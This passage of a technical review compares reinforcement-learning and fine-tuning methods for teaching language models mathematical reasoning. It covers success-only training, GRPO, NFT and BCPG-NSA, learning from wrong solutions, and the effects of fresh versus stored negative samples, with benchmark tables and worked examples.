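| Reinforce-Rej | Only on problems with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 95% on Llama. The Llama result is more informative because Qwen's mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. On Llama, plain REINFORCE, which penalises every failure, scored 3.4 points below RAFT++.

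### Problems with no right sample

Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one piece at a time on the Llama model to find out why it fell behind GRPO, and tracked accuracy on the training problems. The largest gain came from dropping problems for which all four samples were wrong, while dropping problems with four right samples did little. Reinforce-Rej, the version that drops both kinds, had slightly higher accuracy and steadier entropy. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

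GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all the sampled answers to it receive the same reward, so it automatically skips that problem. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering is GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE.

Problems that the model almost never solves can do harm because the penalties on only four samples don't cancel out, so the update is mostly noise. Groups where all four samples fail are common, making up 66% of groups at a solve rate of 10%. Filtering them out also reduces the total weight that REINFORCE puts on failures at that solve rate, from nine times the weight on successes to about 2.4 times.

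One result doesn't fit this account. Subtracting the group's mean from each reward also gives every all-wrong group a weight of zero, and it balances successes and failures exactly. Yet it did not improve on REINFORCE, and it moved the model further from its starting point. The filter clearly helped REINFORCE, but the experiment doesn't show whether the filter alone explains GRPO's results.

Reinforce-Rej, which had the highest average on both models, still penalises a failure when another sample for the same problem succeeded. The evidence is therefore against penalising every failure, but penalties may still help on problems the model can sometimes solve.

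Xiong and colleagues suggest that penalizing wrong solutions adds so little because marking solutions by their final answer is too coarse. They expect training with these penalties to be less stable than imitating right solutions. The marks on right solutions are just as coarse, but a misplaced penalty can do more damage because, unlike imitation, it does not weaken with repetition.

They also concede that a model trained only on successes produces less varied solutions over time. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. This may be partly because RAFT++ keeps training on problems the model always solves, where training can only shift the model by chance towards some correct solutions over others.

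Like penalties, a higher upper clipping limit can preserve variety. Xiong and colleagues raised the limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.0128 on one batch of samples instead of 0.012. This change kept entropy steadier on Llama and improved the later stages of training.

*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (Xu and Fang, 2026) adds more safeguards of this kind. Its method, POPO, trains only on fresh correct solutions and gives more weight to those that are already likely under the model. It also rewards entropy and keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a second copy, whose weights slowly track the model's own. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO averaged 63.1% across five benchmarks with eight attempts per problem, against 61.2% for GRPO. Its most prominent result, 36.67% against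 30.00% on AIME 2025, is a difference of two problems out of 30.

POPO's lead seems to depend on its additions. Xu and Fang removed them one at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the results on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. Full POPO scored 37.3%. It scored 32.9% with all right solutions weighted equally, 31.7% without aligned representations and 30.9% without slow updates to the second copy. GRPO, which had none of these additions, scored 33.3%. Success-only training can therefore compete with GRPO, but the comparison doesn't show what penalties would contribute to a method that already had these additions.

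### The same problems and the same verifier

If GRPO does better mainly by ignoring problems without contrast, success-only training should catch up when it skips them too. Chaudhry (2026) tested this prediction in *Is It RL or Data?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and generated number puzzles. Each puzzle gives a range of integers and steps to apply to them, such as keeping the even numbers or squaring each number. The answer is a count, a sum or a similar result.

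The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the untrained model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the untrained model and chose the best of nine training configurations for each set. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a single configuration from earlier work and sampled 19,200 solutions from the current model over 300 steps. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

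| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Curation did not help RFT, contrary to the prediction Chaudhry registered before training. RFT already ignores problems with no right sample, so it had less to gain from the filter. The filter also removed 20 of the 34 hard problems, and for at least 15 of those, the 192 samples had included a right solution that RFT could have used.

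GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO models solved 40.7% after training on easy problems, 52.7% after the curated set and 58.0% after the mixed set. With 64 attempts on each of 100 test problems, however, the untrained model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models about 96%, so GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

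Fresh samples account for part of the difference. When Chaudhry split RFT on the curated problems into three rounds, each starting with samples from the latest model, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. That recovers 3.2 points of the 10.9-point difference, or about 30%. This share is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

The remaining 7.7 points can't be credited to the penalty alone. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, drew more of them and used a higher learning rate. It also weights successes differently. RFT keeps every correct solution, so a problem solved seven times out of eight adds seven times as much training data as one solved once. In GRPO, each success on the easier problem gets an advantage of 0.38 and the single success on the harder one gets 2.65, so the successes on each problem have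 the same total weight. In RFT's mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 solutions came from hard problems. GRPO's extra weight on hard successes could therefore explain much of its gain on hard problems, even without penalties.

None of these runs trained only on successes while resampling after every update, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations. Its results are also compatible with the RAFT++ result, because Xiong and colleagues resampled at every iteration and used hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry reused at most 100 problems and, in the main comparison, sampled solutions to them only once.

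### Taking only the penalty out of GRPO

A more direct test keeps GRPO's sampling and its weights on successes but sets every negative advantage to zero. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, 2026) ran this test on three small models trained on 1,800 grade-school problems. The results are averages over five English-language mathematics benchmarks.

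| Model | GRPO | GRPO without negative advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.1% | 19.8% |

Removing the penalty lowered the two larger models' scores by 1.6 and 0.3 points, which fits the claim that successes are nearly enough. Without the penalty, the smallest model's reward fell and its solutions shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps, and it finished below its untrained score of 19.8%. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable.

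The reward makes the collapse harder to interpret. It gave one point for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format. If all eight solutions are wrong and only one has the right format, GRPO's normalisation turns that 0.1 into an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get. The "positive" solutions in this run therefore included well-formatted wrong ones, which were probably most common with the weakest model. Standard GRPO used the same reward and did not collapse, so the penalties did protect the model. But the risk came partly from rewarding wrong answers for their format, which training on right answers alone would not do.

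### Success-only training with fresh samples at every step

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) ran success-only training that was fully on-policy, collecting new samples after each update. The models judged programs instead of solving problems. Each model read two to five programs and had to pick the one that passed all its tests, without running any of them. The training reward was reliable because the researchers had already run the programs. They trained three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen for 781 updates each, using GRPO or a form of RAFT. Random guessing would pick the right program 32.1% of the time.

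| Model size | RAFT accuracy | GRPO accuracy | RAFT answers in readable form | GRPO answers in readable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.3% | 44.4% | 73.4% | 99.3% |
| 7B | 52.7% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| 14B | 67.2% | 80.5% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

GRPO led by 12 to 13 points at every size, a much larger difference than Xiong and colleagues found in mathematics. But the cause seems to change with size. Answers that the scorer can't read count as wrong, and GRPO's reward included a penalty for breaking the format. Dividing each accuracy by the share of readable answers gives 44.0% for RAFT and 44.7% for GRPO at 1.5B, 62.2% and 69.8% at 7B, and 69.2% and 83.9% at 14B. This correction is rough, since models may fail to finish more often on harder cases. Still, it suggests that the smallest model mainly learned from GRPO to finish with a readable answer, while the largest became much better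 at choosing the program.

The training curves are consistent with this reading. RAFT's reward grew steadily for the 1.5B model but levelled off and then declined at the larger sizes, where GRPO's kept improving. RAFT cost less, at about 13 dollars per update for the 14B model against 37 for GRPO, but there is little reason to spend the savings on more updates once the reward has stopped rising.

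RAFT came close to GRPO on one evaluation, where the wrong programs were hard to tell from the right one because they passed between 70% and 90% of their tests. With the 14B model, RAFT scored 65.2% and GRPO 66.8%. In training, the wrong programs had failed at least half their tests. GRPO's penalties therefore helped most on comparisons like those in training and barely helped the model generalize to harder ones.

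Which successes the model trained on mattered as much as whether it also trained on failures. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the 14B model on every right answer, it scored 51.2%. Limiting RAFT to five right answers per problem, which stops easy problems from dominating, raised this to 67.2%, the figure in the table. That 16-point gain is larger than the remaining gap to GRPO. RAFT++ scored 60.4%, so its ratios and clipping helped less here than the limit did. A better way of weighting successes might narrow the gap further.

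The comparison also doesn't control for learning rate, which was twice as high for RAFT, or for penalties on overlong answers and on moving away from the starting model, which only GRPO had. Each result comes from a single training run. But stale samples can't explain RAFT's deficit, because both methods always sampled from the current model.

### Adding failures to a supervised loss

In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with success-only training and add failures while still using supervised learning. Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), relies on the fact that a model of right solutions also determines a model of wrong ones.

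Suppose the current model, π_old, solves a problem with probability p. Its solutions are a mixture of right ones, distributed as π⁺, and wrong ones, distributed as π⁻:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)=p\,\pi^+(y\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi^-(y\mid x).$$

RFT trains the model to imitate π⁺. Rearranging the equation gives π⁻ in terms of quantities that are known or being learned. If the model in training, π_θ, stands in for π⁺, the implied negative model is

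$$\pi_\theta^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)-p\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p}.$$

NFT then fits this implied model to the failures by ordinary imitation. No second network is needed, because the only trainable part of the formula is π_θ. Writing R for the ratio π_θ/π_old, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}}=\begin{cases}-\log R & \text{for a right solution,}\\[4pt]-\log\dfrac{1-pR}{1-p} & \text{for a wrong one.}\end{cases}$$

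In the apple problem, the model wrote "3 + 2 = 5, 5" and gave "+" a probability of 0.6, "−" 0.3 and "×" 0.1. Only "−" leads to the right answer, so p is 0.3 if we treat this token as the whole solution. At the start, π_θ equals π_old, and the implied negative model also gives "+" a probability of (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6)/0.7 = 0.6. The true share of "+" among the failures is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. To raise the implied probability from 0.6 to 0.86, training must lower the model's own probability of "+" from 0.6 to zero. Training the implied model to imitate failures therefore makes the real model less likely to produce them.

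Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on failures alone in this way leads to π⁺, which is also the target of RFT's training on successes. The penalty also weakens as the wrong solution becomes less likely. Its gradient with respect to the solution's log-probability has size pR/(1 − pR). With p = 0.3, that is 0.43 at the start, 0.18 once the wrong solution has lost half its probability and 0.03 once it has lost nine tenths. With reversed imitation, the size would stay at 1.

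The result is closely related to GRPO. At the start of an update R is 1, so a right solution has a weight of 1 and a wrong one −p/(1 − p). Multiplying both by √((1 − p)/p), which gives more weight to hard problems, gives exactly GRPO's two advantages. The methods differ only when training reuses samples and R moves away from 1. GRPO then cuts off the gradient once R passes a fixed limit, while NFT gradually reduces the penalty.

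In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to each token, using the solve rate for the whole problem. If a wrong solution becomes more likely during training, the penalty grows and would become infinite at R = 1/p, so they cap it. Loosening the cap to allow much heavier penalties reduced accuracy.

The experiment compared NFT with a version of RFT that also resamples from the improving model. Both methods used the same set of about 17,000 problems and the same general settings. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

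| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Training on successes alone produced 83% of NFT's improvement on the smaller model and 78% on the larger. GRPO led RFT by only 1.2 points at 7B, so Chen and colleagues largely reproduce the small gap that Xiong and colleagues found on the same model. But NFT and DAPO gained more from the failures than GRPO did. Entropy fell during RFT training and rose during NFT training.

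On difficult tests, the remaining fifth matters more than it sounds. On AIME 2025, the 32B model reached 19.1% with RFT and 31.5% with NFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures become more valuable as models grow, because a large model already imitates well and is limited mainly by its uncorrected mistakes. The corrected *Aletheia* figures show the same trend. However, the 7B model in the NFT comparison had specialised training in mathematics and the 32B model did not, so the larger gap at 32B may partly reflect how much mathematics each model knew at the start.

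## The case for keeping the sound parts of failed solutions

NFT and GRPO both lower the probability of every step in a failed solution, including the sound ones. A four-line answer has few sound steps to penalize, but models trained to reason at length write thousands of tokens, check their own results and try second approaches, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer may contain many sound steps. *Learning from Failures* (2026) raises this objection to GRPO.

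*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must add up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but then calculates 105 + 196 as 299 instead of 301 and gets 7 × 299 = 2,093. Two steps later it checks this by adding all 14 numbers one at a time and reaches 2,107, the right answer. But it then returns to the formula, repeats the error and answers 2,093. A uniform penalty makes the successful check less likely as well as the error.

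### Imitating failed solutions

Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model can learn anything useful from wrong solutions. They fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and another copy on 19,000 of its correct solutions to the same problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) | 10.00% | 13.33% |
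| R1's wrong solutions | 41.67% | 34.00% |
| R1's right solutions | 52.75% | 39.42% |

The wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement that the right ones did. Yang and colleagues describe the shortfall as 5–10%, but it is 11.1 points on the first test and 5.4 on the second. They attribute the shortfall to the flawed steps and the improvement to the checking and changes of approach found throughout R1's failed solutions.

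Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found almost no shortfall in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and fine-tuned several models on either the 22,222 right solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right solutions, and 94.7% of their improvement. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not match the two sets by problem, so the wrong solutions came more often from harder problems, which may have helped the models trained on them.

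Yu and colleagues argue that the student learns how to organise a long solution but learns few of the facts in it. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on those same problems, compared with 36.4% after training on right solutions. If it had memorised the facts, training on wrong solutions should have hurt most on these problems. Larger models also gained about as much from problems they could already solve as from a random selection.

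Adding wrong solutions helped less as the number of right solutions grew. With 512 right solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong solutions for every right one raised this to 26.4%. The larger mixture contained six times as much data, so the result shows that adding wrong solutions is better than adding nothing, but it doesn't show that they are as good as extra right ones.

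Training on wrong solutions can even work better than training on right ones for tasks unlike the training data, as Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes*. They collected Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on either right or wrong solutions, using the same number of each. The table gives the average lead, in percentage points, of training on wrong solutions over training on right ones.

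| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| General reasoning, including MMLU | +12.0 | −2.4 |
| Planning and medicine | +4.1 | +1.4 |

Models trained on right solutions did slightly better on the kind of task they had trained on, while models trained on wrong solutions did better on other tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because wrong solutions are more varied. Right solutions resemble one another, so a model fits them quickly and may overfit over the 20 passes through the data in these runs. Wrong solutions take longer to fit, and models trained on them had higher entropy while reasoning.

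But many of these "failures" were probably not failures of reasoning. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions (about 71%) to marking errors, where either the reference answer was wrong or the checker misread the model's answer. For MMLU, it did so for only 2,024 of 8,697 (about 23%). The 12-point lead came from the mathematics set, where most of the rejected solutions may have been sound. It is therefore good evidence against discarding everything a verifier rejects, but weak evidence that models learn from mistakes.

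Training on right and wrong solutions together also worked about as well as training on the wrong ones alone. Models trained on mathematics solutions averaged 65.2% on general reasoning with both kinds, 65.3% with only wrong solutions and 53.4% with only right ones. Tian and colleagues therefore propose training on all the solutions, without using the right and wrong labels, and giving more weight to those whose loss falls slowly from one pass to the next. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, this raised the mathematics average from 52.7% to 55.2% and the general reasoning average from 65.6% to 67.3%.

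In all three studies, the students imitated another model that was already good at working through problems in steps. Even from a wrong R1 solution, a student can learn how to divide up a long problem, check a result and start again. It can learn much less of this from its own failures, because they contain only what it already does. Imitating a teacher's failures gives the student a better way of working, while penalising its own makes its existing mistakes less likely, so the two methods can both help without contradiction.

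### Softening the penalty on sound steps

Yang and colleagues propose BCPG-NSA (behavior constrained policy gradient with negative sample augmentation) as a compromise for handling a model's own failures. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned long reasoning from R1, sampled 32 solutions per problem, and kept the 2,069 problems with both right and wrong solutions. This left 66,208 solutions, of which 14,896 were wrong, with an average length of about 8,000 tokens.

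A small text-segmentation model first divides each wrong solution into steps by meaning, because splitting at line breaks, though simpler, can break one thought across two steps or combine separate thoughts in one.

The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, then judge every step. After an error, Claude is instructed to mark a step as wrong if it builds on the error and as sound if it corrects the error or starts a new approach. A step counts as sound only if Claude accepts it and the process reward model scores it above 0.6, a threshold chosen to make the two judges agree as often as possible.

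In one failed solution printed by Tian and colleagues, a model reads a graph's scale as 40 miles per grid line instead of 20, so it calculates an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The first rule marks every step after the misreading as wrong, even though those steps follow logically from it. Hwang and colleagues would not have penalized them.

Finally, training maximises

$$J=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\sum_{j}\beta_{ij}\,(r_i-\bar r)\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x,y_{i,<j})-\frac{\tau}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

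Here r is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the solve rate, and j indexes the tokens. The factor β_ij is 1 everywhere except in the sound steps of wrong solutions, where it is set to β. If 24 of the 32 solutions are right, each token in a wrong step has a weight of −0.75. A token in a sound step of a wrong solution has a weight of −0.375 if β = 0.5. If β = 0, training ignores the token, and if β = −0.5, its weight is +0.375, so the model learns to imitate it.

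The squared term stops the penalty from growing without limit. With a uniform weight of −0.75 and τ = 0.001, the value used here, the squared term balances the negative weight on a single solution once the solution's log-probability has fallen by 750. For a solution of 8,000 tokens, that is an average fall of about 0.09 per token, which lowers each token's probability by roughly 9%.

All the methods in the next table used the same stored solutions for training. LiveCodeBench tests whether the improvement carries over to programming, which was not in the training data.

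| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.58 | 49.58 | 91.80 | 52.40 | 66.09 |
| RFT | 62.92 | 50.75 | 92.20 | 52.69 | 64.64 |
| DPO | 69.83 | 49.00 | 92.88 | 51.61 | 65.83 |
| GRPO on stored samples | 70.50 | 50.90 | 92.08 | 52.97 | 66.61 |
| Same objective, uniform penalty | 70.50 | 52.00 | 93.98 | 53.26 | 67.44 |
| BCPG-NSA, β = 0.5 | 72.17 | 54.42 | 93.36 | 53.84 | 68.45 |

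Softening the penalty raised the average score by one point. Scores rose by 1.7 and 2.4 points on the AIME tests and by 0.6 on code, but fell by 0.6 on MATH500. Yang and colleagues averaged the AIME scores over 40 attempts, which reduces the noise from sampling, but the tests still contain few problems.

RFT lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by almost eight points. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already trained on R1's solutions to many of the problems, so RFT replaced those solutions with the model's own poorer ones. If so, who wrote a solution can matter more than whether it is correct, since imitating R1's wrong solutions greatly improved a Qwen2.5 model, while imitating its own correct solutions made this model worse.

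The ablations leave some doubt about why softening helps. The table shows the average score on the two AIME tests for different ways of marking the 118 million tokens in the failed solutions.

| Who marks the sound steps | Tokens marked sound | AIME average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (uniform penalty) | None | 61.25 |
| Process reward model | 38 million | 63.08 |
| Claude | 65 million | 62.75 |
| Both must agree | 26 million | 63.30 |

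These totals imply that the two judges gave the same mark to about 57% of tokens, compared with 48% expected by chance. They can't both be accurate, yet using either one gave most of the benefit. Weakening the penalty might therefore help almost regardless of which tokens are chosen. Halving it on 26 million of 118 million tokens reduces the total penalty on failures by about 11%, which shifts the balance between successes and failures. The ablations don't include a control that weakens the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which would show whether the benefit comes from identifying the sound parts or from reducing the total penalty.

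The method was not very sensitive to β. Accuracy rose and then fell as β decreased from 1, and even β = −0.5, which rewards the steps marked sound, beat the uniform penalty. A second round on 1,000 harder problems brought the AIME average to 63.88, compared with 62.42 for two rounds with the uniform penalty.

### Which failures teach most

If some failures are more useful for training than others, choosing which ones to use may matter as much as deciding which steps to penalise. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained two small add-ons to Mistral-7B, one to imitate right answers and the other wrong ones. They scored each option by subtracting its log-probability under the second model from its log-probability under the first. This applies the penalty when the model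 chooses an answer, not during training.

Mistral-7B scored 60.0% without training and 66.3% after training on the right answers alone. Adding the second model, trained on wrong options from the same questions, raised the score to 81.2%. One such option was "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound. When the second model was trained on wrong answers from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", the score was about 70%. Most of the improvement came early, with almost 15 points added by going from 64 to 128 wrong answers. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average.

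Hamdan and Yuret conclude that near misses bring out knowledge the model already has. Training on right answers had made those answers more probable but had hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. However, the test required the model to reject the same kind of option that the second add-on had trained on, so the model may partly have learned how exam writers word wrong options. The method also can't readily be used to write solutions, so it's unclear whether near misses help as much in long reasoning.

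Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the idea on full solutions. They reversed the usual reward to train a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. The reward was highest for a wrong answer in the proper format whose reasoning scored well with a reward model and a language-model judge. They then built DPO pairs with these wrong solutions as the rejected responses and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The target models had already been trained with GRPO. The figures are averages over seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

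| Further training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitating failed solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO against ordinary failures | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against plausible failures | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Using plausible failures gave better results than using ordinary ones on all three models, but improved on GRPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's printed averages are too low because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Its headline gain of 2.03 points is calculated from those averages and is relative to the 7B model that imitated failures, not to GRPO alone.

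An ablation gives more direct evidence that plausibility matters. When Di and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B without GRPO, the plausible failures raised its mathematics average from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they left the reward model's score out of the generator's training, the average fell to 32.3%, below the original 33.3%. The plausible failures contained more false facts and misused theorems than ordinary failures, and fewer obvious breaks in logic. The comparison in the table is less direct because it changes the source of the failures as well as their plausibility.

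Variety among the wrong attempts also helps. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined a teacher's wrong attempts to a right solution, inserted a short reflection prompt between them, and fine-tuned on the whole sequence. They used more wrong attempts when the teacher failed often and in different ways. With 15,000 examples, this beat RFT by 6.1 points on LLaMA3-8B and 3.0 on DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000, the gains fell to about 2.5 and 2.1 points, which matches the finding by Yu and colleagues that failures help less when right solutions are plentiful.

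Deng and colleagues then kept the number of wrong attempts fixed and varied which ones they chose. LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common wrong answer. The varied attempts also led to shorter solutions, at 1,056 tokens instead of 1,603. Including up to four wrong attempts worked better than including one, but allowing six did not help further.

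### Finding the error in a long solution

A method can spare the sound parts of a failed solution only if it can identify them, which is harder when the model corrects itself. Most work on step labels looks only for the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the usual reason, that later steps inherit the error and so can't be clearly labelled right or wrong on their own. But in the solution about multiples of 7, the first error comes in step 2 and the correct sum in step 4. A method that stops at the first error either ignores the successful check or penalises it.

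*Beyond the First Error*, by several of the researchers behind BCPG-NSA, measured how well three process reward models handle such corrections. All the test solutions reached the right answer, but in one set every step was right, while in the other the model made an error and then corrected it. The figures show the share of solutions that each process reward model judged correctly.

| Process reward model | No errors | Errors corrected later |
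|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The Qwen model did best here, and Yang and colleagues used it in BCPG-NSA. Yet only 63% of the individual steps it marked as sound in long solutions were sound. Requiring Claude's agreement may remove some of these false acceptances, but it also penalises sound steps that either judge misses.

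Sampling several continuations from each step, as Setlur and colleagues did to estimate step values, does not solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared labels from eight continuations with human labels and found that they agreed on 61–67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. General-purpose models with 14 or 32 billion parameters did no better than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Discounting continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step raised agreement to 67–71%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low on finding the first error.

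The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, continuations from two models led to the same label for only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower on longer solutions.

Continuations also take a lot of compute for long solutions. The researchers used some 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs to label about a million steps with eight continuations each, or about 83 seconds per step. If the failures in BCPG-NSA had 15 steps each, as in the example about multiples of 7, they would contain about 220,000 steps, and labelling them at that rate would take around 5,000 GPU-hours. Training took only about 900 hours on newer GPUs, so labelling would no longer be a minor part of the compute, as it was on the short problems of Hwang and colleagues. Asking a language model to read each solution avoids the continuations, but the quality of the labels then depends on that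 model's judgement.

Another option is to look for the last error that the model never recovers from. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) does this for robots. A vision-language model watches each failed attempt and finds the last visible error without a recovery. Training then drops the penalty on everything after that error, so the robot isn't penalized for actions it took when it could no longer complete the task. In the multiples of 7 example, this rule would skip the first error, which the model corrected, and select a later return to 2,093. But it would still penalize everything up to that point, including the step that found the right sum.

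## Fresh and stale negatives

BCPG-NSA reused a fixed store of failed solutions and needed a squared term in its objective to keep from penalizing them indefinitely. Fresh failures, which the current model has just written, have less need of such a safeguard because they stop appearing as training makes them unlikely. When training reuses stale failures, written by an older version or a different model, it can keep penalizing them even after they become unlikely.

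### One penalty or many

Each log-probability penalty pushes a token's logit by −(1 − π), where π is the token's current probability, so repeated penalties on one stored failure grow from 0.5 to 0.99 as π falls from 0.5 to 0.01. With fresh samples, the token appears only a fraction π of the time, so the average push per sample is

$$-\pi(1-\pi),$$

which shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01 over the same range. The table shows roughly how many updates each kind of sample needs to make a wrong token rare when the model is choosing between two tokens, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.5.

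| Probability of the wrong token | Updates with fresh samples | Updates on one stored failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 540 | 28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 51 |
| 1 in a million | 5 million | 74 |

Huo and colleagues prove that repeated penalties on a stored sample reduce its probability exponentially. Fresh sampling, on average, multiplies each penalty by the token's current probability. With that weighting, the probability falls only in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

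Training on the stored failure removes the mistake faster, which is an advantage for the first few dozen updates. Once the mistake is rarer than one in ten thousand, reducing it further brings almost no benefit, but each update still changes the weights that the model uses for everything else.

### Where the probability goes

Each penalty also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability, which can promote a different mistake. In the apple problem, suppose that earlier training has reduced the probability of the wrong token "+" to 0.01, and that the model now gives 0.55 to "×", which is also wrong, and 0.44 to the correct "−". A stored failure containing "+" doesn't show which of the other two is better, but penalising it with a step size of one raises the logit of "×" by 0.55 and that of "−" by only 0.44. After five such updates, "×" has a probability of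 about 0.83, and after ten it has more than 0.99. Fresh sampling would correct this, because the model would write "×" more often, fail, and be penalised for it.

Penalising a response that is already unlikely moves probability from nearly everything else to whatever the model currently favours most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It can make the model repeat itself with high confidence.

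DPO can also make the right solution less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the right and wrong solutions both start with a log-probability of −50, and training moves them to −55 and −80. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08, but the right solution is now about 150 times less likely than before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Displacement is most likely when the model represents the two responses similarly, and a right and a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem often share most of their text. It could therefore be another reason, besides misplaced credit, for the poor results that Setlur and colleagues got from arbitrary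 pairs.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three values of β, adjusting the learning rate so that the first updates were about the same size. With β = 0.001, the model reached 80.9% on MATH-500 and then collapsed, as the log-probabilities of both the right and the wrong solutions dropped sharply. With β = 0.01 and 0.1, training stayed stable but accuracy peaked at 80.3% and 78.3%, so the higher values also limited what the model learned from the failures.

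### Tajwar and colleagues on sampling and penalties

Early comparisons of preference methods often changed both the source of the samples and the form of the loss. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Methods that sampled from the current model or used a negative gradient generally did better than offline methods that only imitated good responses. The benefits were complementary, and sampling from the current model mattered most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses.

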